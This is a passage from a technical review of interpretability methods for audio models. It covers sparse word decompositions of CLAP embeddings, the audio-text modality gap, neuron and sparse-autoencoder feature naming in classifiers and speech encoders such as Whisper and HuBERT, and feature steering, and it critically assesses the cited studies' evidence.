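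The tests also used longer descriptions than people would want to read. Bhalla and colleagues cite research suggesting that people best understand explanations with fewer than 32 concepts. When Zhang and colleagues allowed only 20 to 40 words, classification still worked about as well as with plain CLAP, but retrieval became much worse at about 60 words and below. Their published examples show only the three or five words with the highest weights and leave out most of the words that contribute to the classified vector.

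One of these examples, from Clotho, has the caption "A person is pouring something metal into a dish." Zhang and colleagues described it with each of their three lists:

| Word list | Top three words and their weights | Cosine similarity to the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | rainstick 0.170, gold 0.112, rattling 0.096 | 0.856 |
| Pruned | coffee 0.130, bongo 0.100, rattle 0.098 | 0.871 |
| Clustered | coin-spinning 0.170, rattling 0.151, corn 0.129 | 0.857 |

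Zhang and colleagues point out that all three descriptions include a form of "rattle", which is encouraging. The other words may also be less arbitrary than they look, because rainsticks, coffee beans, grains of corn and spinning coins can all rattle. CLAP may therefore represent the clip mainly by its texture and much less by what is being poured. But a reader who saw only "coffee, bongo, rattle" would form a very different idea of the recording from one who saw "coin-spinning, rattling, corn". The similarity scores are no help in choosing between them, and the description that starts with "coffee" has the highest score.

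The choice of list had no consistent effect on accuracy either. The pruned list did worse than the baseline and clustered lists at classification, but the baseline did worse than the other two at finding a recording from text. Lists of 3,000 or 5,000 tags gave about the same results as lists of 2,000.

Interpreting a similarity of 0.86 requires knowing what an irrelevant list would score. On images, Bhalla and colleagues tried a vocabulary of 15,000 random directions, which often matched real words on similarity but was clearly worse at zero-shot classification. Accuracy is therefore the more informative score. It shows that the words cover the directions that separate the classes, though not that each word belongs in the description of a particular image.

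Zhang and colleagues report no random baseline for sound. Random directions would probably do badly, because 2,000 directions are few for a space of 1,024 dimensions, while Bhalla and colleagues had 15,000 for 512. A rough calculation suggests that the best 40 of 2,000 random directions would reach a similarity of about 0.5. A fairer control would be 2,000 real words unrelated to sound, such as legal and financial terms, passed through the same text encoder. All text embeddings have something in common regardless of their meaning, so these words could score much higher than random directions. If they reached 0.8, most of the 0.86 would come from having many text vectors to choose from rather than from having suitable words.

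Zhang and colleagues also tried adjusting each embedding before the fit, using a linear layer trained to bring recordings closer to the text for their class. This raised accuracy on TUT2017 from 55.6 to 64.7 percent. However, the words then describe the adjusted embedding, so a high weight for "beach" may come from the linear layer rather than the recording.

### The gap between a sound and its caption

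The Lasso works well only if words and sounds occupy the same part of the space. In practice they don't, a mismatch called the modality gap. Bhalla and colleagues found that in CLIP, two random images have an average cosine similarity of about 0.3, as do two random captions, but an image and a caption average about zero. Images and captions each fill a narrow cone, and the two cones point in different directions.

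Suppose every embedding in the shower example had a third number that depended only on the medium, 0.5 for texts and −0.5 for recordings. "Shower" would be at (0.8, 0.6, 0.5) and the recording at (0.8, 0.6, −0.5), which lowers their similarity from 1 to 0.6. Although "shower" is the right word, this poor score would be the best possible, because weights can't be negative and every word adds to the third number.

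SpLiCE corrects for this on images by subtracting each medium's average embedding before the fit. When Bhalla and colleagues left out the correction, accuracy fell, the rebuilt embeddings were further from the originals, and the words were less similar to those in human captions.

Zhang and colleagues describe no such step for sound, and their formula uses CLAP's embeddings of the recording and the words unchanged. The fit still reaches similarities of about 0.86, so the gap between sound and text doesn't prevent it from working, but some words may be included mainly to compensate for that gap. One sign of this would be words that appear in the descriptions of nearly all recordings.

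*COMET* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap in a CLAP model trained on WavCaps, a collection of captioned audio. The average audio embedding and the average text embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.60. Combined with the paper's other measurements, this implies that a recording has an average similarity of about 0.37 with its own caption and 0.18 with another recording's caption. CLAP is trained only to match recordings with their captions, and this difference is enough for it to find the right caption fairly often.

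These figures change how we should interpret the 0.86 for the metal clip, although the models differ and the numbers aren't strictly comparable. A caption written by a person who listened to the recording can apparently be much further from the recording's embedding than a mixture of words that starts with "coffee" and "bongo". A high similarity to the embedding is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct description.

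Subtracting the averages removes only part of the gap. Zhu and colleagues trained a model to write captions from text embeddings, then gave it audio embeddings instead. If the two kinds of embedding were interchangeable, it would do as well as a model trained on audio. On Clotho, a model trained on audio scored 26.8 on SPIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions. The model trained on text scored 17.6 without correction and 20.7 after they corrected for the difference between the averages, so the correction made up only about a third of the shortfall.

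### A hundred shared directions

To find the rest of the gap, Zhu and colleagues looked for directions that vary together in sounds and captions. They subtracted the averages from the embeddings of 19,195 pairs in Clotho and searched for a text direction u and an audio direction v that solve

$$\max_{\|u\|=\|v\|=1}\; \sum_i (u \cdot \tilde t_i)(v \cdot \tilde a_i)$$

The tildes mark embeddings after the subtraction. The sum is large if recordings that score high on v tend to have captions that score high on u, and if both scores vary a lot. For example, recordings of traffic might score high on v, and the word "traffic" and its synonyms might score high on u. The search then continues with directions at right angles to the earlier ones, until there are 1,024 pairs. One standard operation, a singular value decomposition of the covariance between text and audio embeddings, finds all the pairs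 in a fraction of a second.

With these directions, the part of the similarity that varies between recordings is approximately

$$\tilde t \cdot \tilde a \approx \sum_{j=1}^{100} \hat t_j\, \hat a_j\, (u_j \cdot v_j)$$

where the hats mark a text's score on the j-th text direction and a recording's score on the j-th audio direction. The sum stops at 100 because the remaining 924 pairs add almost nothing. On test recordings with their own captions, all 1,024 matched pairs of directions contributed 0.1937 on average, and the first 100 alone contributed 0.1931. Similarity between directions that don't belong together was much smaller, at 0.033. Zhu and colleagues found about 100 shared directions in three other CLAP models as well, though Microsoft's was not among them. They measured all of this on Clotho and a similar collection, AudioCaps, and captions that covered music or speech in more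 detail might well produce more.

These directions form a learned vocabulary, and Zhu and colleagues suggest names for some of them based on the highest-scoring captions. The first three are "traffic and birds", "speech" and "machinery". The method looks for whatever varies together, so it can combine sounds like traffic and birds, which often occur in the same recording. Falling coins and percussion with an echo both score high on another direction. This may explain why "bongo" and "coin-spinning" appeared in descriptions of the metal clip, if Microsoft's model groups such sounds in the same way. A recording can also have a negative score on any of these directions, but the suggested names don't describe what a negative score means.

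Zhu and colleagues then kept only the scores on the first 100 pairs and repeated the search for matching sounds and captions. The table shows the percentage of searches in which the correct item came first. In the last column, the directions came from Clotho and the test recordings from AudioCaps.

| Search | All 1,024 numbers | 100 shared directions | 100 shared directions, from Clotho |
|---|---|---|---|
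| Clotho, text to sound | 17.4 | 17.3 | – |
| Clotho, sound to text | 21.9 | 22.0 | – |
| AudioCaps, text to sound | 28.4 | 29.0 | 27.6 |
| AudioCaps, sound to text | 40.7 | 36.9 | 35.0 |

Three of the four searches worked about as well with a tenth of the numbers. The fourth became noticeably worse, so the other 924 directions are of some use for matching. Zhu and colleagues also tried using the 100 directions along which the texts vary most and, separately, the 100 along which the recordings vary most. The correct item then almost never came first, because the directions for texts no longer corresponded to those for recordings.

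The 100 shared directions also closed the rest of the gap in the captioning test. A model trained on the texts' 100 scores and then given the recordings' 100 scores reached 27.5, slightly above the 26.8 of the model trained on complete audio embeddings. When Zhu and colleagues rebuilt full embeddings from the 100 scores, using text directions for the texts and audio directions for the recordings, the result fell to 24.0. Even the shared part therefore points in somewhat different directions in text and audio, and subtracting an average can't correct that difference.

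The small number of shared directions may also explain why such different words rebuild the same sound. In a space of 100 dimensions, any non-negative mixture of 2,000 words can be replaced by an equivalent mixture of at most 100 of them, usually in many ways. Zhang and colleagues allowed 90 to 100 words per recording in their tests. If Microsoft's model also has about 100 shared directions, each recording had roughly one adjustable weight per direction, so a good fit would be unsurprising.

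### What no word list can name

Zhu and colleagues call the remaining 924 directions the tail, and found that they account for roughly 9 percent of the squared length of an average audio embedding. Text embeddings have a tail too, but the audio and text tails vary almost independently. When a recording has an unusual value in its tail, no part of its caption's embedding reliably changes with it.

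SpLiCE and its audio version represent each word only by its text embedding. A word can name something in the audio tail only if its embedding varies with that thing, and the tail consists of the directions where this hardly happens. A longer list doesn't help, since every additional word goes through the same text encoder. The fit can leave out the tail and still reach a similarity of about 0.95 if it gets everything else right. It can also raise the similarity by reproducing part of the tail with words whose vectors happen to point the right way, but those words have nothing to do with what the tail contains.

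Nobody has established what the audio tail contains. A captioning model trained and tested on the tail alone scored 6.3, compared with 3.9 for a model given no information about the recording and 26.8 for one given the whole embedding. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the tail contains little that is useful for captions. Much of it may be noise, as Bhalla and colleagues suspect of the part of CLIP embeddings that cannot be rebuilt from words. But captions leave out much of what people can hear, such as the room, the quality of the microphone or the character of a voice, so a test that scores only captions would miss these properties even if the tail encoded them clearly.

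Whether this matters depends on how the embedding is used. A zero-shot classifier compares recordings with texts, so the tail has almost no effect on its answers, and a description in words can cover nearly everything it relies on. Many other systems train a new network on the output of CLAP's audio encoder, and that network can learn to use any of the 1,024 numbers. If it learned to recognise a faulty machine by the factory microphone used for the training recordings, it might do so through the tail. A list of words could then describe every recording accurately but leave out the property that decided the answer.

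## Naming the units of sound classifiers and speech encoders

Most audio networks, unlike CLAP, have no text encoder. Researchers can still name a network's neurons and features from the recordings that activate them most, as they do with images and text. But people find it hard to describe what the recordings have in common, and audio captioning models miss much of what matters in speech.

### Naming neurons from captions

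*AND* (Wu, Lin and Weng, 2024) brought this approach to audio networks. Its name stands for Audio Network Dissection, after the Network Dissection method for images. SALMONN, a language model that accepts audio, first wrote a detailed caption for each recording in ESC-50, a collection of 50 kinds of everyday sound. This took about 40 hours, after which the method can work with text alone. For each neuron, the language model Llama 2 summarises what the captions of the five most activating recordings have in common, then does the same for the five least activating. The method deletes any point from the first summary that also appears in the second, because a shared point, such as a lack of background noise, is probably true of the whole collection.

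The method can also label a neuron from a fixed list of words, choosing the word whose scores best track the neuron's activations, as CLIP-Dissect does. Here CLIP's text encoder scores how well each word fits each caption. Wu and colleagues compared this with using CLAP to match words directly with the recordings, and with using Llama 2 to choose a word based on the neuron's summary.

Wu and colleagues tested all three methods on the output neurons of three classifiers, because the correct names of these neurons are known. One classifier is AST, which was trained on labelled recordings throughout. The other two are versions of BEATs, which was first trained on unlabelled recordings. One version then had all its layers trained on ESC-50, and the other only its last layer. The table gives the percentage of each classifier's 50 output neurons that each method named correctly.

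| Classifier | Its own accuracy (%) | Words matched with captions | Words matched with sound by CLAP | Word chosen by Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AST | 95.0 | 100 | 96 | 72 |
| BEATs, all layers trained | 89.8 | 76 | 74 | 52 |
| BEATs, last layer trained | 84.8 | 58 | 46 | 16 |

The perfect score for AST depends on having chosen the best of five ways to compare a word's scores with a neuron's activations. Wu and colleagues tried all five and reported the best result for each classifier. For the caption method on AST, the results ranged from 2 to 100 percent. Wu and colleagues could pick the best one only because they knew the right names, which nobody knows for neurons inside the network.

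For 120 inner neurons of AST, Wu and colleagues instead rated from 1 to 5 how well each description fitted the five recordings that activated the neuron most. The summaries averaged 3.49, words matched with captions 3.24 and words matched by CLAP 2.73. They did the rating themselves after a small trial with crowdworkers went badly, probably because it is hard to describe precisely what several recordings have in common.

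One neuron responded most to church bells, an alarm clock, a creaking door and two recordings of clapping. CLAP named it "steam rushing", and the caption method named it "bell-ringers crucifying". The summary described loud, clear, high-quality sounds that would suit a video game, and mentioned a frog that appears in none of the recordings' labels. "Loud" may well be right, because across AST, neurons with "loud" in their descriptions did respond to recordings with a larger amplitude, which doesn't depend on the captions. But 41 percent of all neurons had "loud" in their descriptions, so the word does little to distinguish them.

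### Removing the named neurons

If the names are right, removing every neuron named after a sound should harm recognition of that sound more than recognition of others. Wu and colleagues tested this for each of the 50 classes. The table shows the average change in the classifier's raw score for a recording's class. "Terms from summaries" means they removed a neuron if its summary contained the class's name.

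| Classifier | How they chose the neurons | Number removed | Change for the named class | Change for other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AST | Terms from summaries | 2,808 | −10.73 | −6.83 |
| AST | Words matched with captions | 3,317 | −7.18 | −7.41 |
| AST | Words matched by CLAP | 3,317 | −4.19 | −4.03 |
| AST | At random | 3,000 | −13.52 | −13.48 |
| BEATs, all layers trained | Terms from summaries | 2,677 | −2.00 | −0.51 |
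| BEATs, all layers trained | At random | 3,000 | −0.55 | −0.55 |
| BEATs, last layer trained | Terms from summaries | 2,906 | −0.65 | −0.55 |
| BEATs, last layer trained | At random | 3,000 | −0.72 | −0.73 |

The best evidence for the names comes from the fully trained BEATs, where removing the neurons named for a class hurt that class about four times as much as the others. On AST, removing the named neurons also hurt the named class more than the rest, but removing a similar number of random neurons hurt it even more, so the named neurons can't be the ones most necessary for AST to recognise that sound. When only the last layer of BEATs was trained, the names made almost no difference.

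Matching words with captions named every output neuron of AST correctly, but the neurons it picked out for a class inside the network mattered no more for that class than for any other. A method's accuracy on output neurons therefore does not reliably show whether its names for inner neurons are correct.

Wu and colleagues point out that other neurons may compensate for those removed, which would make good names look worse than they are. The names are fairly coarse. Removing the "water drops" neurons from the fully trained BEATs also made it much worse at recognising toilets flushing and water being poured.

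### Combinations of acoustic terms

Captions mostly describe what made a sound, but a neuron may respond to a quality that many sources share, such as high pitch. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (Das and Hitzler, 2026) therefore describes neurons with 16 terms for measurable properties. A three-second clip counts as "bright" if the centre of its frequency spectrum is in the top quarter of the training clips, and as "dark" if it is in the bottom quarter. The same cutoffs define "rich" and "pure" as a wide and a narrow spread of frequencies, and "loud" and "soft" as high and low energy.

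A program names each neuron by searching for a logical combination of terms that fits the clips that activate the neuron strongly (at least 60 percent of its highest activation) but not those that activate it weakly (at most 20 percent). One neuron in a music genre classifier was named "bright and not rich". Such a name has an exact definition, so a computer can decide whether it fits a new clip without a captioner or a human listener.

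Das and Hitzler used fresh audio to test the names given to the last 32 hidden neurons of a genre classifier and of an instrument classifier. In the first of two stages, a name passed if at least half of the clips that fitted it strongly activated its neuron. The names of nine genre neurons and ten instrument neurons passed, each tested on ten clips.

The second stage used further clips and the Mann-Whitney U test, which compares every clip that fits the name with every clip that doesn't. U is the number of pairs in which the fitting clip activates the neuron more. The published results match groups of ten clips, which give 100 pairs. By chance, U would average 50 with a standard deviation of about 13.2, so

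$$z = \frac{U - 50}{13.2}$$

For the instrument neuron named "bright and loud", the fitting clip won all 100 pairs. For a genre neuron named "crisp and smooth", it won only 57, although seven out of ten fitting clips had activated this neuron strongly in the first stage. Seven genre neurons and nine instrument neurons reached the usual 5 percent significance level. With Holm's correction for testing several neurons at once, seven genre neurons and six instrument neurons would remain significant.

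The tests are careful, but they cover an easy case. The classifiers are small networks that receive 57 acoustic measurements, not the sound itself, and the terms are based on some of the same measurements. "Bright" is a threshold on one of the network's inputs, so unsurprisingly some neurons track it. Finding such a neuron in a network that works directly from a recording would be harder and more informative. Das and Hitzler also didn't remove any neurons, so the tests show what activates them but not what they contribute to the answer.

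### Sparse features of two speech networks

Single neurons are often polysemantic in audio networks too. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on two widely used speech networks, Whisper and HuBERT. OpenAI's Whisper transcribes speech, using an encoder to process the sound and a decoder to produce the text. HuBERT has only an encoder, which learned from speech without transcripts by predicting labels for hidden parts of a recording.

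Both networks produce 50 activation vectors per second of audio, so each vector, or frame, covers 20 milliseconds. In the versions that Aparin and colleagues studied most closely, a frame has 768 activations at each of the encoder's 12 layers. Each layer's SAE converts these into 6,144 features, of which about 50 are active per frame on average. Aparin and colleagues also tried the audio codec EnCodec but left it out because its features weren't sparse enough.

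Each SAE was trained on just under 2,800 hours of audio, roughly 45 percent music, 40 percent speech and 15 percent other sounds. Small collections of coughs, alarms and similar sounds were given extra weight so that the SAEs would learn features for them. Even so, few features were specific to everyday sounds, because most that responded to them also responded to music.

Aparin and colleagues used five methods to find out what the features represent. The simplest was to take a reference set of 1,000 samples and listen to the ones that activated a feature most.

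For speech, the researchers could also use existing names from linguistics. A phoneme is a sound that distinguishes one word from another, such as the "b" in "bat". A program matched transcripts to recordings to label each frame with a phoneme. If a feature was active mostly during one phoneme, the researchers named it after that phoneme. In the last layer of Whisper, 92 percent of test frames had at least one active feature named after the correct phoneme, and in HuBERT 89 percent did.

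This scoring is generous because many features can be active at once. If features named "b", "p" and "m" are all active during a "b", the frame counts as correct, even though a reader couldn't tell from the names which sound it was. A stricter test would use only the name of the most active feature.

The third method was to search for single features that could pick out sounds with a given label. In HuBERT's fourth layer, one feature detected whispering with an F1 score of 0.6. Both networks had features for laughter, sighs and sneezes, but no single feature reliably detected breathing or animal sounds. Because the search chose the best of thousands of features and many thresholds, the scores would probably be lower on new recordings.

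The fourth method averaged the spectrograms of one-second windows around the moments when a feature was active. If a feature marks the start of speech, the average should have little energy before the middle and much more after it. Aparin and colleagues used this method to find one HuBERT feature for the beginning of speech and another for the end. A caption of the recording would probably not mention either event.

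### A feature for "ba" named "a man is speaking"

The fifth method was automatic labelling, which researchers had developed for language models. Aparin and colleagues extracted the frames in which a feature was active, joined them into two-second pieces and had a captioning model describe each piece. GPT-4o mini then combined the captions into one name. This produced useful names that the datasets' own labels lacked, including "ringing alarms", "birds chirping" and "guitar playing".

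The automatic naming failed on the details of speech. One feature responded to the syllable "ba" but was named "a man is speaking". The captioning model had learned mainly from music and everyday sounds, so it could recognise speech but not describe the individual speech sounds. Cutting out the frames made this worse. For a feature that responds to a vowel, the pieces consist of many people making the same short sound, which the captioning model may mistake for a conversation.

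The name "A man is speaking" is too broad, because the feature is active only when the man says "ba". A man probably was speaking in those recordings, so someone who listened to them to check the name would likely accept it. A detection test would also miss the error unless the comparison recordings included men saying other syllables.

Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, studied networks that learned from speech without transcripts and found directions in their activations for phonetic properties across 96 languages. One such property is voicing, the vibration of the vocal cords that distinguishes "d" from "t". Adding the difference between the activations for "d" and "t" to those for "p" gives those for "b". A captioner that can't detect such differences will give the same name to features that respond to different sounds.

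Phoneme alignment avoids this problem for speech, but it has no names for alarms or birdsong, so a speech network needs more than one method. Even then, sound seems harder to name than text. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in a text-to-speech model, automatic names predicted the activations of text features with an AUROC of 0.92 but those of audio features with only 0.65 (chance is 0.5).

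### Whether another SAE would find the same features

SAE training starts from random values, so a second run on the same activations can produce different features. A name is less useful if its feature might not exist in the next run. To compare two runs, Aparin and colleagues applied the overlap measure from Network Dissection to the frames in which two features are active. They counted a feature as stable if its overlap with some feature from the other run exceeded 0.5. For example, if one feature is active in 100 frames, the other in 120 and both in 80, the overlap is 80/140, or 0.57, and the features match.

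According to the abstract, over 50 percent of the features remain consistent across random seeds. The detailed results cover only HuBERT and depend heavily on the layer. This table shows the percentage of the 6,144 features that had a match.

| Comparison | Test audio | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two HuBERT runs | Speech | 7 | 29 | 48 | 70 | 51 |
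| Two HuBERT runs | Everyday sounds | 7 | 23 | 37 | 44 | 30 |
| Two HuBERT runs | Music | 6 | 25 | 41 | 55 | 37 |
| HuBERT and Whisper | Speech | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.9 |

Only the later layers pass 50 percent, and none of them does on everyday sounds. In layer 1, only 419 features had a match on speech. Excluding features that are never active would raise the shares somewhat, since those features can't match anything. The low figures for early layers are still a problem for some of the best names. For example, the whispering feature is in layer 4, where fewer than a third of features had a match, so another run might well not produce it.

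HuBERT and Whisper had almost no features in common. Aparin and colleagues think this is because the two networks learned from different data for different purposes. The overlap measure probably also exaggerates the difference, because it requires features to be active at the same moments. Suppose each network has a feature that is active for three frames in response to the same short sound, but one responds a frame later. The two features share two frames out of four, so their overlap is exactly 0.5, which doesn't count as a match. Even so, names found for one network may not apply to another.

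### Erasing the letter "A"

If a vocabulary separates concepts well, removing a few features should erase one concept and leave the others intact. Aparin and colleagues tested this on recordings of five people reading letters aloud. They ranked HuBERT's features by how well each one distinguished the spoken letter "A" and removed them in that order. After each removal, they trained a new classifier to recognise vowels from the remaining features.

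Erasing "A" almost completely required removing 1,152 features, 19 percent of the total. The other vowels remained easy to recognise until more than 27 percent of the features were gone, so the SAE separates the vowels to some extent. According to the abstract, removing "only 19–27%" of features is enough to erase a concept, but that is a very large number of features for one letter. Aparin and colleagues note that removing a few tens of features is enough to erase concepts such as gender or occupation from text models.

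The number of features that must be removed also depends on the classifier. With a standard penalty on large weights, the classifier could no longer detect the letter after only 160 to 400 features were removed. Aparin and colleagues prefer the higher figure obtained without the penalty, because the penalty may prevent a classifier from using information that is still there. But training without the penalty was unstable, since there were more features than recordings.

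When features were added instead of removed, only one or two of the top-ranked ones were needed to recognise a vowel with high accuracy. A feature named "A" can therefore reliably indicate that the network has detected that letter. But hundreds of other features carry the same information, so the network would still detect "A" with that feature switched off.

### Steering Whisper away from imaginary speech

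Whisper sometimes writes fluent sentences for recordings that contain no speech, such as background noise. Aparin and colleagues tried to reduce this by changing its SAE features. For each recording without speech, they counted a false detection if Whisper's estimated probability of no speech was below 0.5.

To choose the features, they trained a linear classifier to predict false detections and took the 100 features with the largest weights, positive or negative. They then shifted each one against its weight:

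$$f_j' = f_j - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\beta_j)$$

Here f is the feature's value, β its weight in the classifier and α the steering strength. The SAE's decoder turns the changed features back into activations, which replace the originals. The table shows the share of false detections in three collections of noise and other sounds, and the percentage of word errors on clear English speech. The plain steering vector is a simpler method that moves the activations along one direction without an SAE.

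| Test | Whisper alone | SAE inserted, no steering | Plain steering vector | 100 features, α = 1 | 100 features, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False detections, MUSAN | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| False detections, FSD50K | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| False detections, WHAM | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Word errors (%) | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 98.4 |

Aparin and colleagues report that moderate steering cut the average false detection rate from 0.37 to 0.11 with hardly any increase in word errors. Strong steering almost eliminated false detections but left Whisper unable to transcribe speech. Part of the improvement came from inserting the SAE, which alone lowered the average to 0.30. They also compared settings on the same collections they used to report the results, which tends to make the best setting look better than it is.

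A follow-up study, *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026), avoided this by keeping the test recordings separate. It steered fewer features, included the much larger Whisper large-v3, and used a broader definition of hallucination that also covers recordings for which Whisper outputs text with high confidence. The table gives the results in percent, with word errors for English and character errors for Chinese.

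| Model and steering | Hallucinations | Errors, clear English | Errors, harder English | Errors, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, none | 72.63 | 3.50 | 10.28 | 21.96 |
| Small, 25 features | 14.11 | 4.45 | 11.34 | 79.01 |
| Large-v3, none | 86.88 | 2.11 | 4.02 | 9.29 |
| Large-v3, 10 features in the last layer | 29.03 | 2.38 | 4.87 | 42.87 |
| Large-v3, 10 features in each of two layers | 27.33 | 3.70 | 7.58 | 59.92 |

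For large-v3, the steering that produced the 27.33 percent highlighted in the abstract nearly doubled the errors in English, although the abstract describes the loss of accuracy on speech as small. Steering only the last layer looks better, since it removed almost as many hallucinations and did much less damage. In Chinese, both models became practically unusable. The follow-up attributes this partly to the SAEs, which were not trained on Chinese speech. But inserting the small model's SAE without steering raised Chinese errors only to about 30 percent, averaged over the layers, so the steering probably did most of the damage, and the 25 features evidently affect more than hallucinations.

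A low hallucination rate is also easy to achieve if accurate transcription doesn't matter. In the follow-up, steering the first layer of the small model reduced the hallucination rate to below 1 percent but raised the word error rate to 124 percent, which is possible because added words count as errors. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Null Token Knows* that researchers should always report how much real speech such methods delete.

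They also show that SAE features aren't necessary for this task. The small Whisper model wrote text for 96.2 percent of their recordings without speech. When they discarded recordings with a high no-speech score, using a threshold that rejected at most 10 percent of real speech, the figure fell to 4.3 percent. They chose the threshold on the same recordings, so it may do worse on others. Losing up to a tenth of real speech is also a serious drawback. The results aren't directly comparable with those of the SAE studies, which judged hallucinations by Whisper's internal scores rather than by whether it wrote any text.

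The main limitation for a concept vocabulary is that a classifier chose which features to steer, without using their names. The experiments show that the features affect Whisper's behaviour, but they would have worked equally well if the features had no names. Testing a name such as "birds chirping" would require steering that feature alone and checking that Whisper's behaviour changes on recordings of birds but not on recordings of traffic.

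## Language models that hear or produce speech

An audio language model takes both sound and text as input. An encoder turns a recording into a series of vectors, or sound tokens, and a language model processes them together with the words of a question such as "How does the speaker feel?" A text-to-speech language model reads text tokens and produces sound tokens one by one, and other networks then turn the sound tokens into audio. In both kinds of model, text and sound tokens pass through the same layers and share one stream of activations.

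Features are harder to name in language models that hear or produce speech. A feature called "laughter" might respond to the sound of laughter, to the written word or to both. A sound token is also too short to recognise by ear. In the text-to-speech model CosyVoice3, each one covers 40 milliseconds, which is not long enough to tell whether someone is laughing. A labeller can read the word that activates a text feature, but to label a sound feature they need to hear more of the recording, and most of the added sound has nothing to do with the feature.

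A feature's layer is not enough to determine whether the feature represents text or sound. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) used the logit lens, which applies the model's last step to the activations at any layer to get a ranking of tokens. For speech input, the top-ranked tokens were mostly speech tokens in the first two or three layers, text tokens up to about layer 25, and speech tokens again at the end.

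### Choosing clips in which a feature stays active

Faisal, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *AR&D* (Audio Retrieve and Describe), trained an SAE on Qwen2-Audio, an open model with 7 billion parameters that answers questions about recordings. The training data were 108,317 captioned clips from WavCaps and 10,039 clips of emotional speech from IEMOCAP. The main SAE has eight times as many features as the layer has activations, and at most 250 features are active at each token.

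To name a feature, the method first looks for the clips that represent it best. The mean activation over a clip is a poor guide because a very brief burst can produce a high mean. Faisal and colleagues therefore multiply the mean by the coverage, which is the share of tokens where the feature is active:

$$r = \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t\right) \times \frac{\text{number of tokens with } z_t > 0}{T}$$

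Here z is the feature's value at each of the clip's T tokens, and r is the representativeness score. Suppose two clips have 100 tokens each. The feature has a value of 10 at 10 tokens in the first clip and a value of 2 at 50 tokens in the second. Both means are 1, but the coverage, and therefore the score, is 0.1 for the first clip and 0.5 for the second. The method ranks the second clip higher, and its caption is more likely to mention what the feature responds to.

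The score works better for sustained sounds like rain than for brief ones like a slamming door. If the feature responds to slamming doors, the first clip may well be the clearest example in the collection, but the feature's value in those 10 tokens would have to be 50 to match the second clip's score. Features for brief sounds may therefore get names based on clips where they are only weakly active.

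An audio captioning model describes the four clips that score highest on a feature, and Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters names the feature by summarising what the captions have in common. The method keeps only the 5,000 features that seem to represent a single concept most clearly. It ranks features by using CLAP to embed the four most representative and four least representative clips for each one. A feature ranks high if its most representative clips are much more similar to one another than its least representative clips are.

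Faisal and colleagues compared the names with the reference labels of 10,231 test recordings from FSD50K. A name matched a label if their CLAP similarity was above 0.7, and each name could match only one label.

| How the clips were chosen | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, without an SAE | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| SAE features, random clips | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| SAE features, mean activation | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
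| SAE features, coverage | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| SAE features, both multiplied | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Combining the two measures clearly helps. The comparison with neurons is less informative, since even randomly chosen clips led to better matches than the neurons did. The paper's finding that later layers do better than earlier ones is hard to rely on, because at least one of its tables must be mislabelled. In one table, the highest single-concept scores for layers 5, 16 and 26 are 9.17, 9.31 and 9.33. In another, the same three scores are for three sizes of SAE at layer 26, and no score for layer 5 exceeds 7.06.

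### CLAP as selector, matcher and judge

Experts also listened to the representative clips for 50 randomly selected concepts, wrote their own descriptions and rated the automatic names from 0 to 5. The names averaged 4.29, compared with 2.13 for names of neurons. The average CLAP similarity between the automatic names and the experts' descriptions was 0.84 for concepts and 0.47 for neurons. BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model, was 0.92 for concepts and 0.23 for neurons.

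CLAP selects the features, matches their names with the reference labels and measures part of the agreement with the experts, so an error in CLAP could affect all three steps. If the version used here groups falling coins with echoing percussion, as one of Zhu and colleagues' models did, a feature that responds to both could pass the filter as a single concept. The name "percussion" could then count as a match for a label about coins.

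The expert ratings are the best evidence that the names fit the clips, because they don't use CLAP for scoring. But they cover only features that passed CLAP's filter, and the experts heard the same clips the names were written from. A name that is too broad, like "a man is speaking" for HuBERT's "ba" feature, would get high ratings.

The steering results are also independent of CLAP's scoring. Faisal and colleagues set a feature linked to an emotion or to the speaker's gender to a fixed value while Qwen2-Audio answered questions about recordings. They report how often the answer shifted to the intended one:

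| Intended change | Neurons (%) | SAE features (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral to happy | 13 | 75 |
| Sad to happy | 8 | 68 |
| Happy to angry | 4 | 47 |
| Female to male | 9 | 61 |

Llama 3 wrote the names and also judged the answers. This is less worrying than if it had judged its own names, because it is easy to tell whether a written answer says "happy". A bigger problem is that the only comparison is with neurons. Steering an SAE feature with an unrelated name, such as "rainfall", by the same amount would show how many answers change merely because the model has been disturbed. The emotion test also used recordings from IEMOCAP, a collection that had helped train the SAE and name its features.

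### Text, audio and mixed features

AR&D describes every feature by how its clips sound. In CosyVoice3, this would miss features that respond to the text. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* therefore first checks where each feature is active. CosyVoice3 processes an instruction about the voice, then the text to be spoken, then the speech tokens. The researchers trained SAEs with 16,384 features on several layers and found the 20 tokens that activated each feature most. They classified a feature as audio if at least 16 of these were speech tokens, text if at most 4 were, and mixed otherwise.

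Gemini 3.0 Pro then names each feature. For text features, it receives passages with the active token marked. For audio features, it receives one-second clips with the active token in the middle, and for mixed features it receives both. Each clip contains 25 speech tokens, 24 of which are context. Gemini can recognise laughter in such a clip, but it has to guess which of several speech sounds in the middle activated the feature.

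The proportions of the three kinds of feature change through the network. Mixed features make up 47 percent of the total at layer 12 but 4 percent at layer 20, where 74 percent are audio features. At the last layer, 83 percent are text features. The researchers think that the middle layers combine text with sound and that layers 16 to 20 prepare the speech.

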